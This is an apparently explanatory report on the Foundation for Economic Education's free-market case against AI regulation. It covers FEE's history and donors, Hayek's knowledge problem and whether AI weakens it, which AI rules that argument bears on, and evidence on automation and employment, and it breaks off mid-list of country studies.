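# The Foundation for Economic Education's libertarian case against AI regulation

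## What is the Foundation for Economic Education, and what has it published on AI?

The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) is an American libertarian nonprofit that teaches free-market economics, mostly to students and their teachers, and publishes short signed articles on its website. Leonard Read, a former general manager of the Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce, founded it in 1946, and historians of the movement usually call it the oldest free-market think tank in the United States. In 2026, several of its writers argued that artificial intelligence cannot replace markets, that machines raise living standards, and that legislators should try existing law before writing new law for AI. Most of these arguments apply ideas that FEE has taught since its early years.

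### History, size and networks

Read had decided in the 1930s that the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of economic intervention, was inefficient and immoral. FEE's early opposition to Social Security, minimum wages and the Marshall Plan followed from that view. Its early funders included businesses such as Sears, Quaker Oats and Inland Steel. Today FEE lists individual liberty, private property and limited government among the principles it teaches. It has offices in Atlanta and had 48 employees in 2024, the year Diogo Costa became its president.

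FEE's latest audited figures, in its *Financial Statements and Independent Auditor's Report* (2026), cover the year to March 31, 2025. Contributions were $6.30 million and expenses were $7.44 million, including about $500,000 in donated advertising services. Net assets fell by $1.5 million to $13.4 million, and a paper loss of $953,000 on cryptocurrency explains much of the fall. The loss is connected to a gift from Roger Ver, who donated $1 million in Bitcoin Cash on the condition that FEE keep it permanently in that currency and spend any earnings in it too. FEE says it relies entirely on private donations. In May 2020 its president at the time, Zilvinas Silenas, explained why FEE would refuse government loans under the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law.

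FEE spends its money mainly on seminars and webinars ($2.40 million) and online media ($2.45 million). According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), in 2024 it published 322 articles, which drew 3.8 million page views, and ran 112 training programmes for teachers in 23 states. It also counted 27,286 "student engagements" in American classrooms and 42,818 in Latin America, though these figures may count the same person more than once.

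FEE calls its overall plan the Liberty Pipeline. It begins with social media and classroom visits, moves on to publications and in-person seminars, and ends with training for future leaders of what FEE calls the liberty movement. By October 2026, the student programmes on its website included a Hazlitt Fellowship, a Mexico City Hackathon and a summer campus. Teachers could take a certification course in "financial intelligence" or use FEE's lesson materials. *The Freeman*, a magazine FEE published until 2016, has returned as a Substack newsletter. FEE also uses AI as a teaching aid, and its annual report lists "AI tools" next to its digital library.

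FEE belongs to the State Policy Network, an association of free-market think tanks across the American states. It also has ties to the Atlas Network, which funds and trains similar groups around the world. FEE's Spanish-language programme won Atlas's *Smith Student Outreach Award* in 2023, and only groups that have received an Atlas grant can win it, so FEE is an Atlas grantee. That does not necessarily make it a formal partner, since Atlas offers some opportunities to groups outside its partner list.

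Becoming an Atlas Network partner requires little. According to Atlas Network's *FAQ*, a partner pays no fee but must share the network's commitment to limited government and free markets, raise money from a range of voluntary sources, and have a budget for at least one full-time employee. Partners can apply for grants, training and awards. Atlas says it does not direct or influence what they do. According to Atlas Network's *Become a Partner*, the network has nearly 500 member organisations in 96 countries.

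### "I, Pencil" and the knowledge problem

Read's best-known work is "I, Pencil" (1958), an essay in which a pencil describes where it came from. Its cedar comes from the American West and its graphite from Ceylon. The loggers and miners rely on other people to make their saws, their rope and even their coffee. None of these people could make a pencil alone, and most of them are not working because they want one. Yet together they make pencils cheaply and in great numbers, with nobody in charge of the whole process.

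Economists in Read's tradition call this spontaneous order, meaning a pattern, such as a market or a language, that arises from many people's separate actions without anyone designing it. In his FEE article *The Wisdom of the Market* (2026), Peter Boettke, an economist at George Mason University, uses an older example from Adam Smith, who observed that even a woollen coat needs farmers, spinners, dyers, merchants and shippers whom no one person directs. The claim is about the connections between a pencil factory and everyone else, since managers plan a great deal inside the factory.

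Under central planning, one authority decides what an economy produces and who gets it, instead of leaving this to market prices. Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner cannot gather the scattered, changing knowledge that an economy uses, which is called the knowledge problem. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words or data, like a shopkeeper's feel for what the regulars will buy. Economists now debate whether AI changes this. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) think that powerful AI calls for a reappraisal of Hayek's argument.

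Hayek (1899–1992) was an Austrian-born economist who shared the Nobel Prize in 1974. He set out the argument in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), which Daron Acemoglu (2023) calls his most celebrated work in economics. He lectured for FEE, and in 1947 he started the Mont Pelerin Society, an association of free-market intellectuals. He counted FEE among the society's inspirations, and FEE helped pay for it. He also encouraged the British businessman Antony Fisher to found the Institute of Economic Affairs in London, and Fisher later founded Atlas.

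Henry Hazlitt (1894–1993), an American journalist who wrote *Economics in One Lesson* (1946), helped Read found FEE and was its first vice-president. The fellowship is named after him, and FEE's writers still quote him on machines and jobs.

### The articles on AI

Five articles from 2026 contain the main arguments:

- **March 23.** Sergio Martínez, a senior writer on FEE's staff, argues in *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026) that algorithms can process economic data but cannot replace the markets that generate it.
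- **March 30.** Boettke argues in *The Wisdom of the Market* that an economy is not a computation waiting for a big enough computer, because prices come into existence only through real exchange.
- **August 12.** Mani Basharzad, a research associate at the Institute of Economic Affairs, argues in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026) that governments should hold off until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm.
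- **October 8.** Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, argues that the law on fraud, negligence, discrimination and so on already covers AI, and that legislators should look for real gaps before filling them.
- **October 26.** Dawson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of AI?*, argues that AI gives ordinary people the kind of help that only the rich could once afford, and that people would not use it so widely if they saw no benefit.

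These writers differ somewhat on regulation. Basharzad wants to see harm before lawmakers regulate. Chisholm would accept a rule before anyone is hurt if lawmakers identify the danger, show why current law falls short, and fit the remedy to the danger. The two could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a danger that might arrive suddenly and be hard to reverse. Dawson acknowledges legitimate questions about whether heavy AI use is good for people.

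The wider free-market camp is also divided. Basharzad was answering "We Must Act Now", an open letter that called for new incentives, guardrails and institutions for AI. Its signatories included two prominent free-market economists, Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, as well as Joseph Stiglitz and Paul Krugman, who are usually on the other side. He writes that he is surprised by their willingness to back immediate intervention.

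FEE's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists many earlier articles, going back to Benjamin Seevers's "Biden's New AI Executive Order Will Harm Consumers" (November 2023). They include Walter Block's "Why We Shouldn't Be Concerned about AI Replacing Jobs" (January 2025) and Gabriel Giguère's "Don't Follow Europe by Over-Regulating AI" (February 2026). A few headlines suggest more worry about AI, including Alyssa Serebrenik's "ChatGPT Changed the World—Now Corporations Want to Control What Comes Next" (March 2025) and Jake Scott's "Deepfakes and the Digital Wild West" (July 2025). Lika Kobeshavidze opened a September 2025 article for FEE with the electricity and water that every chatbot question uses. Worrying about AI doesn't necessarily mean supporting regulation, and a headline is weak evidence of an author's conclusion.

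FEE's outlook on AI is much older than ChatGPT. T. Norman Van Cott's "Fear Not the Robots – Jobs Aren't Scarce" (2016), on FEE's *Robots* page, and Tim Worstall's "The Future of A.I. Cannot be Centrally Planned" (2018), on its *AI* page, could both run among the 2026 articles under the same titles. Recent AI systems are thus a new case for an existing general view. A good general theory ought to apply to new cases, so this doesn't make the view wrong, but it is a reason to ask whether a given article's conclusions would have been different if AI had turned out differently.

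None of these authors speaks for FEE. The closest thing to an institutional position is an announcement that FEE (2024) signed in its own name, launching AI Pencil, a chatbot that answers questions using FEE's library. The announcement begins, "We're proud to be techno-optimists at FEE," but it is about technology in education and takes no position on regulation. It therefore doesn't support the claim that "FEE opposes AI regulation," though FEE's mission of limited government and the articles it has published make its inclination clear.

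### How the articles circulate

Some of FEE's articles on AI have also appeared in other outlets. The Montreal Economic Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, first published Boettke's argument as a paper, *Markets and Machines*, and ran a shorter version as *No Matter How Good AI Gets, It Won't Beat Markets*. FEE republished the shorter version with the institute's permission, and the Substack newsletter quoththeraven also ran it, under FEE's title. Dawson's article first appeared at FEE on October 26. Three days later the Georgia Public Policy Foundation, a state-level think tank, reprinted it with credit to FEE.

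The reprints name their origin, so the practice isn't underhand. But finding the same argument in four places gives a reader no more evidence for it than finding it once.

### Donors and independence

Grantable's *Foundation for Economic Education Inc*, a profile based on US tax filings, puts grants to FEE between 2022 and 2025 at $10.9 million from 85 funders. Vanguard Charitable gave the most, $2.0 million, followed by DonorsTrust with $1.1 million. The Sarah Scaife Foundation gave $750,000, the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation $425,000, and Atlas, listed under its older name, $80,200. In its appeal *Help Us Build the New Liberty Pipeline*, FEE announced a three-year, $1.5 million grant from the John Templeton Foundation, starting in September 2025, for seminars and fellowships.

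The public record does not show whether AI firms fund FEE's work. No technology company is among the 25 largest funders on Grantable's list, but this is only limited evidence that AI firms don't contribute. Vanguard Charitable and DonorsTrust together account for nearly 30% of the total, and both are donor-advised funds, which pass on money for clients they need not name. A direct gift from a company also would not appear in a grantmaker's filing, and SourceWatch's *Foundation for Economic Education* quotes FEE's own website as saying that businesses have been among its supporters.

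Critics of such networks think the overall pattern of funding matters more than any single donation. The Observatoire des multinationales' *Foreign influence?* traces Atlas's backing to the Koch family, the Templeton Foundation and companies in oil, tobacco and pharmaceuticals, and links the network to an anti-regulation agenda. SourceWatch's *Atlas Network* calls Atlas a "Johnny Appleseed" of antiregulation groups. On AI in particular, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit. They found 249 cases in 100 news stories about four AI policy events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. One of the most common mechanisms was spreading a narrative, typically that regulation stifles innovation. SOMO's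 *Innovation or irrelevance*, on lobbying in Brussels, reports that think tanks repeated much the same narrative during the fights over EU technology law.

This criticism is aimed at Atlas and the technology industry, and applies to FEE only by extension. A funder's interest does not refute an argument. If Boettke is right that prices cannot exist without exchange, he is right no matter who paid for the paper. Atlas's assurance that it directs nobody is a weaker defence, because a funder can simply choose people who already agree with it. Such funding affects which arguments get written down and repeated, so someone who reads only FEE's articles will see a selection of the arguments.

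FEE's writers also argue from motives. Dawson notes the suspicion that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have called for regulation because red tape would shut out smaller competitors. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether the regulation is a good idea, just as the Scaife and Bradley money doesn't settle whether Dawson is right. Motives matter most when readers have to trust an author's choice of facts. Basharzad's labour-market figures are therefore more open to suspicion than Boettke's theory of prices, though anyone can check the figures against other data.

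## Why do FEE's writers say AI cannot replace markets, and does that count against regulating AI?

Boettke thinks every big advance in computing revives the hope that planners could finally calculate what markets do, and he argues against that hope in *The Wisdom of the Market*. The article contains no argument about regulating AI, though other writers have applied the same ideas to it. These ideas are a strong argument against central planning. They also count against some kinds of AI regulation but barely apply to others.

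### Boettke's argument

Writing for FEE, Boettke starts with Adam Smith's example of the woollen coat, and his remark that the cooperation needed to make one would "exceed all computation". A century later, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto saw that matching resources to people's preferences would take an enormous number of equations, even in a modest economy. An economy with a thousand goods and a million people has a billion separate demands to balance.

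But a billion is no longer a large number for a computer. If size were the only obstacle, better machines would eventually remove it, and Boettke accepts that planners can still hope for this despite Pareto's point.

He therefore turns from computation to Hayek's knowledge problem and to tacit knowledge. He adds that nobody can list in advance the products that entrepreneurs will invent next year. Most importantly, if prices exist only because of real exchange, a planner who abolished exchange would have no prices to feed into the computer. This last argument draws heavily on Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist. As Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount, Mises argued in 1920 that genuine market prices for things like factories and machines could not form without private ownership of them.

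Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no single mind ever knows everyone's preferences and all the available resources and techniques. If one did, he granted, finding the best use of those resources would be a matter of pure logic. Any two goods would have to trade off against each other at the same rate, at the margin, in all their uses. If a shipbuilder would give up a tonne of steel for two tonnes of timber, and a housebuilder would give three tonnes of timber for it, they can both gain by swapping, so the steel is not yet in its best use.

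The knowledge Hayek had in mind is quite ordinary. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and Hayek thought economic problems arise only because circumstances change. He also thought statistics could not capture this knowledge, since compiling them requires lumping together things that differ in location or quality.

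Hayek's article complicates Boettke's version. Hayek thought that even an all-knowing planner would need something like prices, with a number for each scarce resource that reflects its importance relative to everything else. The planner would calculate these numbers without any exchange. Prices could therefore conceivably come from a source other than exchange. Boettke's case is stronger as a claim about information, because exchange produces the information that a useful price has to contain.

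### What would a planner with perfect records lack?

Boettke uses the example of a rise in the price of wheat. Suppose a drought raises the price from $200 a tonne to $260. A pig farmer who feeds her animals wheat could get the same nourishment from maize for $230, so she switches. A baker has no good substitute, but his loaf contains about half a kilo of wheat and costs three cents more to make, so he keeps baking. Wheat moves from pigs to bread, although neither the farmer nor the baker needs to know about the drought. Hayek made the same point about tin, whose users need to know only that it has become scarcer, not whether a source of supply has disappeared or somebody has found a new use for it.

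A planner with a perfect record of every past sale, harvest and shipment would know that the farmer bought wheat at around $200, but not what she would do at $260, because she has never faced that price. The planner could estimate this from what other farmers did in other droughts, and with a good model would probably get close.

Asking her would be less reliable, because she has every reason to say her pigs can't do without wheat when saying so costs her nothing. A farmer who pays $260 has given some evidence that she means it. The planner would also miss whatever people discover only because wheat is expensive, such as a way to make decent bread with less of it. No record contains that method because nobody knows it at the time of the drought.

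Better prediction helps the planner most with the farmer's habits, less with the farmer's incentive to exaggerate, and least with discoveries that nobody has made.

### Does AI weaken Hayek's argument?

In March 2026 the columnist Thomas Edsall wrote that AI "blasts a gaping hole in Hayek's thesis" and makes possible a new kind of central planning, more likely by corporations than by governments. Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* quotes the column and an email in which Brynjolfsson told Edsall that the risk of extreme economic and political concentration is "very real". Edsall relied on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's 2025 paper, which is more careful than his summary.

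Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a headquarters and some local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the people who run its cafés. When the managers can't pass their local knowledge on to headquarters, local ownership works better in the model, as Hayek would have expected. AI changes this by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can own and by letting headquarters keep track of more branches at once.

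Let *N* be the number of branches and *K* the number that headquarters can process. Let *λ* be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and *α* the share of that value, before any coordination gain, that a manager could realise alone. If all the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

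With 100 branches, an *α* of 0.2 and a headquarters that can process only ten branches, coordination has to make effort about twelve times as valuable before the formula guarantees that centralisation wins. If AI lets headquarters process all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

Some history fits the model. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough or hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Most of this happened before modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict what more powerful systems will do.

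The biscuit chain Mrs. Fields could plan its shops in detail because it bought flour and hired workers in outside markets, and because customers could go elsewhere if it planned badly. A planner for the whole economy has neither advantage. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, the University of Toronto economist Goldfarb questions whether this model supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Goldfarb also thinks AI could instead decentralize business. A franchise's head office has tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, and a restaurant owner with good enough AI might no longer need the head office. The model is therefore a contestable reason to expect larger firms, and it gives little reason to expect central planning to work.

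Acemoglu sides with Hayek on planning in his 2023 column for Project Syndicate. Even if AI could do all the calculations that markets do, he would worry about the power it gave to a central authority. He cites the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, when Stalin had enough information and used it to extract grain.

Acemoglu's other point is more awkward for free-marketeers. He reads Hayek as arguing for decentralisation, with markets as the means. If a large share of humanity gets its information from the same AI model, the market itself will have centralised knowledge, and Acemoglu thinks we may need regulation to undo this. He was worried about Google and Microsoft. More developers now compete at the frontier, and Goldfarb expects competition between models to limit their makers' power, but there are still only a few firms. Boettke does not answer this point in his article.

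Writers in the Austrian school, the tradition of Mises and Hayek, have replied to the AI optimists. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* answers Brynjolfsson and Hitzig by name. It gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower but couldn't list the cues. An AI trained on such meetings would have only the data somebody chose to record. This is the weaker part of the reply. The article concedes that self-driving cars have mastered a skill long treated as a model of tacit knowledge, but argues that reading people is different in kind from driving. That may be true, but a bank needs only a machine that predicts who will repay, not one with the manager's experience.

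The Cosmos Institute's stronger example is the Walkman. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched one in 1979. People came to want it partly because it existed, so no survey could have found the demand beforehand. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept a little of this argument. They think local decision-makers may keep an advantage in periods of turbulence and innovation, though they expect the cases machines can't handle to become rarer.

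### Does AI "only look backward"?

Boettke writes that AI "can only look backward to find data", whereas economic life is forward-looking and creative. This is wrong about AI in 2026. AI agents look up current information, run code, act, and adjust to the results. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention an early case, Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let a language model make every key decision for a small shop. The model made no profit, and some of its choices were absurdly bad. But it was finding out what real customers would do, not just searching old records.

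The claim is true in the sense that all data come from the past, but so do the data that people use. Morita guessed at something new after noticing people taking large stereos to the beach. Boettke adds that an algorithm could hardly have predicted the market for social media influencers 20 years ago, but hardly any people predicted it either.

Boettke's argument doesn't need the claim. An AI shopkeeper that tries out prices on real customers takes part in a market, and it learns from them only because they are free to refuse. If one AI planner replaced all the buyers and sellers, this source of knowledge would disappear, however capable the planner was.

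The planner's best remaining option would be to experiment on the public by setting prices and correcting them when shortages or surpluses appeared. The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed roughly this in the 1930s, and AI would make the corrections much faster. But somebody would still have to think of new products and risk something on them. No one has fully tried computerised planning, either. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for the Soviet economy, but according to the Cosmos Institute the authorities balked at the cost.

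The surviving claim is that no calculation can replace exchange and experiment. This is narrower than it may sound, because it would still hold if AI systems did most of the buying, selling and inventing.

### Does the argument extend to regulation?

A safety regulator can work with much less knowledge than a central planner, who has to decide what everyone makes and who gets it. An engineer can set a minimum strength for bridges without knowing where anybody wants to drive, and builders can then look for the cheapest way to meet it. So even if nobody can run an economy, regulators may still be able to write good safety rules. They can also get rules wrong, because estimating a rule's costs takes knowledge that is scattered among many people, but this problem is much worse for some rules than for others.

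Hayek conceded in 1945 that, for scientific knowledge, a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command all that is known. He added that choosing the experts is itself difficult, and that scientific knowledge is only a small part of what an economy uses. Safety regulators depend on it much more, because whether a chemical is toxic, or whether an AI model gives real help to someone trying to make a weapon, is mostly a scientific question.

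Unlike Boettke, Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, uses Hayek's ideas to argue against AI regulation. In City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* (2026), he compares the debate about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values, to the old debate about planning. Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture warned against the "pretence of knowledge", the belief that experts understand society well enough to direct everyone else's choices. Thierer applies this warning to moratoria on AI development, government kill switches, the nationalisation of AI labs and drug-style licensing. If governments are to ensure that AI is aligned, he asks, "Aligned with whose values?" He also complains about the more than 1,800 AI bills in the American states.

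That is a good question for a government that wants to decide which opinions an AI may express. It has much less force against requiring developers to be able to shut down their own systems, because people with very different values can agree on that. Hayek thought, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), that people find it easiest to act together on something that serves many different purposes, and avoiding a disaster serves nearly all of them.

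Thierer also mentions that over 1,300 employees of AI labs signed a letter calling for "pacing the frontier", which fits badly with his argument. Hayek wanted decisions to draw on the knowledge of "the man on the spot", and some of the people on the spot are asking for restraint. They could be wrong about the remedy, since knowing how to build a model is different from knowing how to regulate an industry, but it's hard to dismiss their worry as the conceit of distant planners.

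Boettke's account of how markets learn also requires that entrepreneurs who bet wrong "bear the cost". When the cost falls on outsiders instead, entrepreneurs have much less reason to stop, and the result is a market failure. Boettke's argument gives no reason to think that AI developers will always bear the cost of their mistakes.

No regulator has perfect knowledge, so it is more useful for critics of AI safety proposals to ask whether a rule leaves people room to experiment. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, suggests this test in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), which contrasts "dynamism" with "stasis". She takes the contrast from Virginia Postrel's book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which she read on Thierer's recommendation.

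### What regulation did Hayek allow?

Hayek accepts more regulation in *The Road to Serfdom* than the book's reputation suggests. In FEE's own condensed edition (2015), he writes that limits on working hours, sanitary requirements and even extensive social services are fully compatible with competition. In the full text, he also mentions banning certain poisonous substances or requiring special precautions in their use, and he judges such rules by whether their advantages outweigh their social costs. He accepts direct regulation of factory smoke and deforestation, which harm people other than the owner. He calls preventing fraud and breaking up monopolies "a wide and unquestioned field for state activity", which leaves room for at least some of what Acemoglu wants.

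Hayek objected mainly to arbitrary power. He contrasted a permanent framework of laws, within which people make their own decisions about production, with an authority that directs economic activity. He didn't mind parliaments delegating the power to make general rules, but he thought it was dangerous to give officials discretion over particular cases, because their decisions would then be arbitrary and still have the force of law.

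Hayek was also wary of rules that force everyone to use the same technology. In *The Road to Serfdom* he admits that people might all be better off if a government made them drive the same cheap car. He would still give up that benefit, because nobody can predict which of many varieties will lead to something better.

Stricter libertarians have noticed how much government intervention Hayek allows. Walter Block, who has defended AI at FEE, calls him "lukewarm, at best" in his support for laissez-faire capitalism in *Hayek's Road to Serfdom*. This doesn't show what Hayek would have thought of a particular AI bill, but citing him isn't enough to rule one out.

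### Which AI rules does the knowledge problem affect most?

It depends on what officials would need to know for the rule to work.

| Kind of rule | What officials would need to know | Weight of the knowledge problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which AI products firms develop, or who gets computing power | Everyone's possible uses for AI, now and later | Very heavy |
| Requiring all developers to use one technical method | That nobody will find a better method | Heavy |
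| Licensing each model on its overall merits | The value and harm of uses that nobody has tried | Heavy |
| Requiring a test for a specific danger before release | Which tests detect the danger | Moderate |
| Making developers pay for harm they cause | What happened, after the event | Light |
| Banning a specific harmful use, such as fraud | That the use is harmful | Light |
| Requiring developers to report accidents | Very little, since the reports supply the knowledge | Light |

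How much the argument counts against a rule depends on the rule's details. For example, AI changes quickly, so a pre-release test that lawmakers write into a statute may soon measure the wrong thing. A law that names the danger and lets developers choose how to show they have dealt with it uses what developers know. It also gives them room to hide problems, so officials would need enough expertise to check their claims.

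It is harder to say whether the knowledge problem counts against a moratorium. Officials could enforce one without knowing much if they could detect large training runs. But to judge whether it was worthwhile, they would have to estimate the value of discoveries that nobody had made yet, and Hayek gives good reasons to distrust such estimates. They would also have to estimate the danger of continuing AI development, as would anyone who opposed the moratorium. The knowledge problem makes both estimates unreliable, and we can't use it to determine which mistake would be worse.

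## Does automation leave workers better off, as FEE's writers argue?

Machines have made workers as a group far richer over the past two centuries, and FEE's writers expect AI to do the same. They rely on Henry Hazlitt, who explained why a machine that replaces workers in one trade usually creates work in others. His explanation depends on an assumption that held for looms and tractors but might not hold for AI. So far AI has not reduced total employment, though employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for work that AI does well.

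### Hazlitt's overcoat maker

Hazlitt wanted to refute the belief in technological unemployment, a lasting loss of work caused by machines replacing workers. In FEE's *The Curse of Machinery* (1964), an extract from *Economics in One Lesson*, he imagines a clothing manufacturer who lays off half his workers after installing a machine that makes overcoats with half as much labour.

Some new jobs appear at once, because somebody has to build the machine. They can't replace all the lost jobs, because then the machine would save no money. Once the machine has paid for itself, the manufacturer has extra profits, and spending them gives work to someone, whether he buys more machines, invests in another industry or buys himself a car. Competitors then install the machine too, and the price of coats falls. If customers respond by buying many more coats, the coat trade may end up with more workers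 than before. If they buy no more coats, they have money left over for other things, which other people have to make.

In an invented example of how this works, labour is the only cost of a coat. A thousand workers each earn $50,000 a year for making 500 coats, which sell for $100 apiece. A free machine then halves the labour each coat needs, competition halves the price, and sales rise by about 41%.

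| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a coat | $100 | $50 |
| Coats sold per year | 500,000 | 707,000 |
| Coat makers | 1,000 | 707 |
| Spending on coats | $50 million | $35.4 million |
| Money left for other goods | None | $14.6 million |

The coat trade now has about 71% of its old jobs, and buyers can spend about 29% of their old coat budget, $14.6 million, on other goods. If labour is also the only cost of those goods, that money pays for 293 jobs at the old wage, the same number the coat trade lost. The country then has as many jobs as before, more coats, and whatever the 293 people now make.

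Hazlitt writes that about 7,900 people in England spun or wove cotton when Richard Arkwright invented his spinning machinery, and that a parliamentary inquiry 27 years later counted 320,000. But he also cites a Victorian historian, William Felkin, who wrote that most of England's 50,000 stocking knitters and their families took forty years to escape the hunger and misery that new machines had caused. Hazlitt finds Felkin's claim implausible, though he grants that the knitters who smashed the machines were rational insofar as they were thinking of their own futures. Forty years is most of a working life, so machines can make workers better off in the long run without ever helping many of the people they replace.

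### What if machines make the other goods too?

The 293 coat makers in the example find new work because customers spend their savings on things that people make. If wages made up only 40% of the price of those things and the rest went to the owners of machines, the $14.6 million would pay for 117 jobs at the old wage. The owners would receive the other $8.8 million and spend it, as Hazlitt would point out, but this would only replace what the remaining 176 workers used to spend.

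Those 176 people might still find jobs by accepting lower pay. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution who opposes steering AI, said on a Cato Institute podcast that the long-run issue is wages, not jobs. A given wage buys more when coats cost half as much, so whether these workers lose depends on how far their pay falls compared with prices.

David Ricardo, one of the founders of classical economics, had a similar worry in 1821. He had once thought machinery benefited everyone, but in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his *Principles*, he concluded that it was often "very injurious" to workers. He imagined a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages and makes a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist takes half his workers off producing food and other necessities and has them build a machine. The next year he still makes £2,000, but he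 has only £5,500 left for wages. An owner can therefore find a machine worthwhile even though total output falls, and in that case there are no savings for Hazlitt's customers to spend. Ricardo thought real machinery usually arrived more gradually. He also opposed discouraging it, because capital would then go abroad.

Economists now usually model automation task by task. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, a French Treasury paper by Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026), describes two opposing effects of AI, which replaces some workers whose tasks it can do and makes other workers more productive. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who developed the best-known model of this kind, add a third effect, the creation of new tasks for people. Workers' total pay equals output multiplied by labour's share. If automation cuts that share from 60% to 45%, output has to grow by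 a third for total pay to return to its earlier level. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces may raise output by much less.

AI that could do most work would make Hazlitt's assumption even less likely to hold. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 15%, output would have to quadruple to keep workers' total income the same. New tasks might not help, since AI could do many of those as well. And if AI could do an hour of someone's work for $3, an employer would have little reason to pay a person much more than that. Output might quadruple, and people who own shares or receive government payments could do very well, but Hazlitt's argument doesn't guarantee that someone with only their labour to sell would be better off.

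There are two reasons to think people would keep some well-paid work. A guest on a podcast from EIG, an American think tank, pointed out that hotels and restaurants still hire pianists 130 years after the invention of the player piano, because customers like to see a person play. The economist Luis Garicano told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that bottlenecks will slow everything down, since inventing a cancer drug faster doesn't shorten its clinical trials. Customers' preference for people could protect some jobs permanently but is unlikely to protect most, and bottlenecks would mainly delay job losses.

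### The "We Must Act Now" letter

The researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the letter that Basharzad was answering. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it on July 13 with more than 200 signatories, 16 of them Nobel laureates. The signatories included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*. Within days, the number of signatories was approaching 2,000.

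Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) prints the full 88-word statement. The signatories write that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years. They think this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They consider both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards possible. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the economics of such AI, and to build institutions that "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". They propose no particular law or tax, and Axios attributes the broad agreement to this vagueness.

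Writing for FEE, Basharzad objects that the signatories make extraordinary claims on remarkably thin evidence. He puts their three points in quotation marks, though the wording differs slightly from theirs. In the third, he leaves out their call to understand the economics and writes "ensure AI benefits society" where they wrote about steering AI.

A follower of Hazlitt would find the call for AI that complements people easier to argue against. In Hazlitt's example, the overcoat machine made coats cheap by replacing coat makers. A government that allowed only machines that complemented tailors might have prevented that gain.

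Basharzad repeats Cochrane's remark that AI is visible everywhere except in the productivity and labour statistics, which he says is where the letter's predictions should already be showing up. But the signatories were writing about the next ten years. Korinek argues for hurrying because steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. Today's statistics can show that the transformation hasn't happened yet, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it will.

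### Is AI reducing employment?

The most detailed American figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The paper follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI, so Brynjolfsson, the letter's lead organiser, agrees with Basharzad about the overall numbers.

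Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

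The gap doesn't prove that AI is responsible. Google economists blamed interest rates, and others blamed overhiring by technology firms (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap persists when they leave out technology firms and adjust for exposure to interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates had peaked. But it shrinks when they control for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of it appeared before ChatGPT. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* therefore presents its findings as descriptive facts, not as estimates of what AI caused.

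Results elsewhere are mixed, though several point the same way:

- **Denmark.** Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with similar firms that didn't, using monthly records of every wage payment in the country. By late 2025 the adopters' employment had fallen about 11% further below its earlier trend. The whole effect came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, and it came from reduced hiring. These firms are too small a part of the economy to affect total employment much.
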